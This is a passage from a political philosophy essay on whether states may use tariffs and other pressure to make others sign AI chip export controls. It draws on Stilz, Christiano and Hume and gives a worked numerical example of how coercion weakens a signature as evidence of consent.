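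*Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (Stilz 2024) builds on this and adds safeguards. Before imposing sanctions, other states should show publicly that the target state's objections are unreasonable. A poor country that insists on coal because it has no other energy is not being unreasonable, though it would be if others offered to pay for renewable power. Sanctions should work through measures such as tariffs, without taking over the running of the country. A body that represents the world's peoples must make the rules by qualified majority, perhaps including majorities in both richer and poorer regions.

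That last requirement rules out an arrangement that some climate scholars favour, in which a few great powers agree on good rules and penalise other states that break them. Stilz thinks this wrongs the other states even if the rules work, because it makes the great powers legislators for the world and treats other peoples as if their judgement didn't count.

The defence seems to cover some AI controls. Keeping AI systems that could help design a pandemic away from people who would start one plausibly falls under peace and security. A government that knowingly let such people buy computing power because the business was profitable would have no right to be left alone, and very few people would object to tariffs or worse against it. A country that profits from smuggling while others bear the cost of stopping it is a free-rider in Christiano's sense.

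American chip controls only partly fit this description. The Commerce Department has cited both military dangers and the aim of maintaining American dominance in AI, and no state has a duty to help another stay ahead. A grouping that secures its members' supply chains is closer to the Sierra Club. Reasonable people also disagree about whether the controls make the world safer, and there is no consensus like the one on climate change. The controls may slow the development of Chinese weapons, or they may speed up China's own chip industry and make cooperation on safety harder. A government could therefore refuse in good faith to align with every American control and instead offer to register data-centre customers and inspect shipments.

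Christiano leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is unreasonable, and he warns of "neo-imperial imposition" by powerful states. With chip controls, the United States writes the rule, judges the refusal, sets the penalty and gains commercially if the other side gives in. Defenders of this pressure can fairly answer that no suitable international body exists and that a catastrophe might happen before one does. Stilz also leaves open what states should do before better institutions are feasible. The defenders' answer justifies pressure for a narrow rule against a serious danger, such as a requirement that a country investigate known smuggling, but not for an open-ended promise to follow whatever controls one government adopts.

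Where the defence does succeed, the signature matters much less, because a state that has a duty to stop its chips from reaching a weapons programme has that duty whether it signs or not. Hume made a similar point about citizens. He thought we should obey governments and keep promises for the same reason, which is that society could not survive otherwise, so we gain nothing by deriving one duty from the other.

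Agreement still matters even then, because the duty is vague. It leaves open how many chips should require a licence, who inspects a warehouse and who pays the inspectors. Several schemes might be acceptable, and states need to settle on one, which a freely negotiated agreement does well. If the stronger side wrote the details alone and used a tariff to get them signed, the weaker side still has a duty to prevent the harm but can fairly complain about the terms.

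### How much a signature proves

Governments also present signatures as evidence that others approve of a rule. *Coercion and Consent* (2014) proposes treating consent as an inference about whether people agree, and says the strength of that inference depends on their options, discretion, information and competence. The strength of the inference from a signature can be expressed in numbers.

Imagine 100 states that approve of a set of AI controls and 100 that disapprove. Without leverage, 80 of the approving states sign and so do 20 of the others, perhaps out of politeness. Approving states are then four times as likely to sign. If a large state threatens tariffs against anyone who refuses, and 95 approving states and 90 disapproving ones sign, a signature is only weak evidence that a state approves.

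| | Approving states that sign | Disapproving states that sign | Odds that a signature favours approval | Share of signatories that approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leverage | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Tariff threat against all who refuse | 95 | 90 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| Help with the cost of compliance | 95 | 20 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |

The threat raises the number of signatures from 100 to 185 but makes each one nearly worthless as evidence of approval. If an observer initially thought a particular state had a 25% chance of approving, a free signature should raise that estimate to 57%, while a pressured one should raise it only to 26%.

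Additional pressured signatures add little evidence that states approve. If a group of states had such similar interests that either all or none of them approved, and each decided separately whether to sign, it would take about 26 pressured signatures to provide as much evidence as one free signature. In practice, governments seldom decide separately. They sign partly because their neighbours have, so the true number would be higher.

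Refusals lose less of their value as evidence under pressure than agreements do. Under the tariff threat, five approving states and ten disapproving ones refuse, so a refusal is twice as likely to come from a state that disapproves. Someone trying to learn what governments think of a rule backed by heavy leverage should look first at the few that refused.

The last row shows that some inducements do not weaken the evidence. Money for customs inspectors helps a government that wants controls and cannot afford them, but it is no use to a government that doesn't want inspections. A general reward, such as a lower tariff on furniture, attracts both kinds of government. Nobody knows the real percentages for any AI agreement. Even without leverage, a non-binding declaration will attract many states that care little about its contents, because signing it commits them to nothing.

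### Restoring the value of agreement

Ratification by a parliament gives exporters, data-centre companies and the public time to object, and it guards against a leader who signs for the sake of a successful summit. But legislators face the same tariff threat as the minister who signed. Ukraine's parliament approved the minerals agreement with no votes against, in the middle of a war. A vote would mean more if the stronger state suspended its threat until afterwards, or if the parliament could send the text back with changes.

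A right to leave is real only if a state that uses it ends up no worse off than if it had never joined. Hume gave the example of a passenger who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Malaysia could leave its pact with the United States on six months' notice, but its exporters would then face whatever tariff Washington chose. Stilz argues that a regime needs the continuing consent of states that govern their people justly and cooperate in good faith, and that their withdrawal is strong evidence that it has become illegitimate.

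Exit can also be too easy, because controls against serious harm don't work if a state can accept restricted chips, withdraw and then sell them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave with three months' notice, but only if they say what extraordinary events have endangered their interests. A workable compromise for AI controls would free a departing state from future rules but keep it bound by its promises about the chips it had already received.

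A say in drafting matters because a state can agree without being threatened or deceived and still get terms it had no part in shaping. Christiano therefore asks for fair negotiation, in which states have equal bargaining power, or at least power proportionate to their populations and what they have at stake. He accepts that this can't be achieved while bargaining power depends on wealth. In the meantime he recommends open multilateral conferences, where rich countries don't like to be seen bullying poor ones, and coalitions of weaker states, which he compares to trade unions. Signing up partners one at a time weakens the bargaining position of these states.

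The best sign that a state had a say in an agreement is that its objections changed the text. West Germany's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts for more because the final version had a fixed term and a role for European inspectors. A state that promises to follow another government's controls, including any later changes, has no say in those changes.

Support that continues after the leverage has ended is the hardest evidence of approval to fake. Suppose 90% of approving governments would keep a control once the threat was gone, against 30% of disapproving ones. Keeping the control would then be three times as likely if a government approved of it, which makes it much stronger evidence than a signature given under pressure. Contract law also considers what a party does after the pressure ends. In the 1970s a shipbuilder forced a customer to pay 10% more for a tanker the customer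 urgently needed. An English judge found economic duress but let the builder keep the money, because the customer had taken delivery and then waited about eight months to claim it back.

Leverage between states rarely ends so cleanly. Malaysia's trade minister disowned the American pact within a month of the tariffs falling, but new tariffs arrived before it was clear what the government would have decided without them. Pressure can also create support for what it demands. Stilz hopes that sanctions will gradually weaken fossil-fuel companies and strengthen their rivals until reluctant states want climate rules for themselves. Chip controls could do the same by favouring data-centre companies that serve only approved customers. A later government that kept the controls to please those companies would be agreeing freely, and other states could hold it to its word. But its support would be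 weaker evidence that the original demand was fair, because the demand had helped to create that support.
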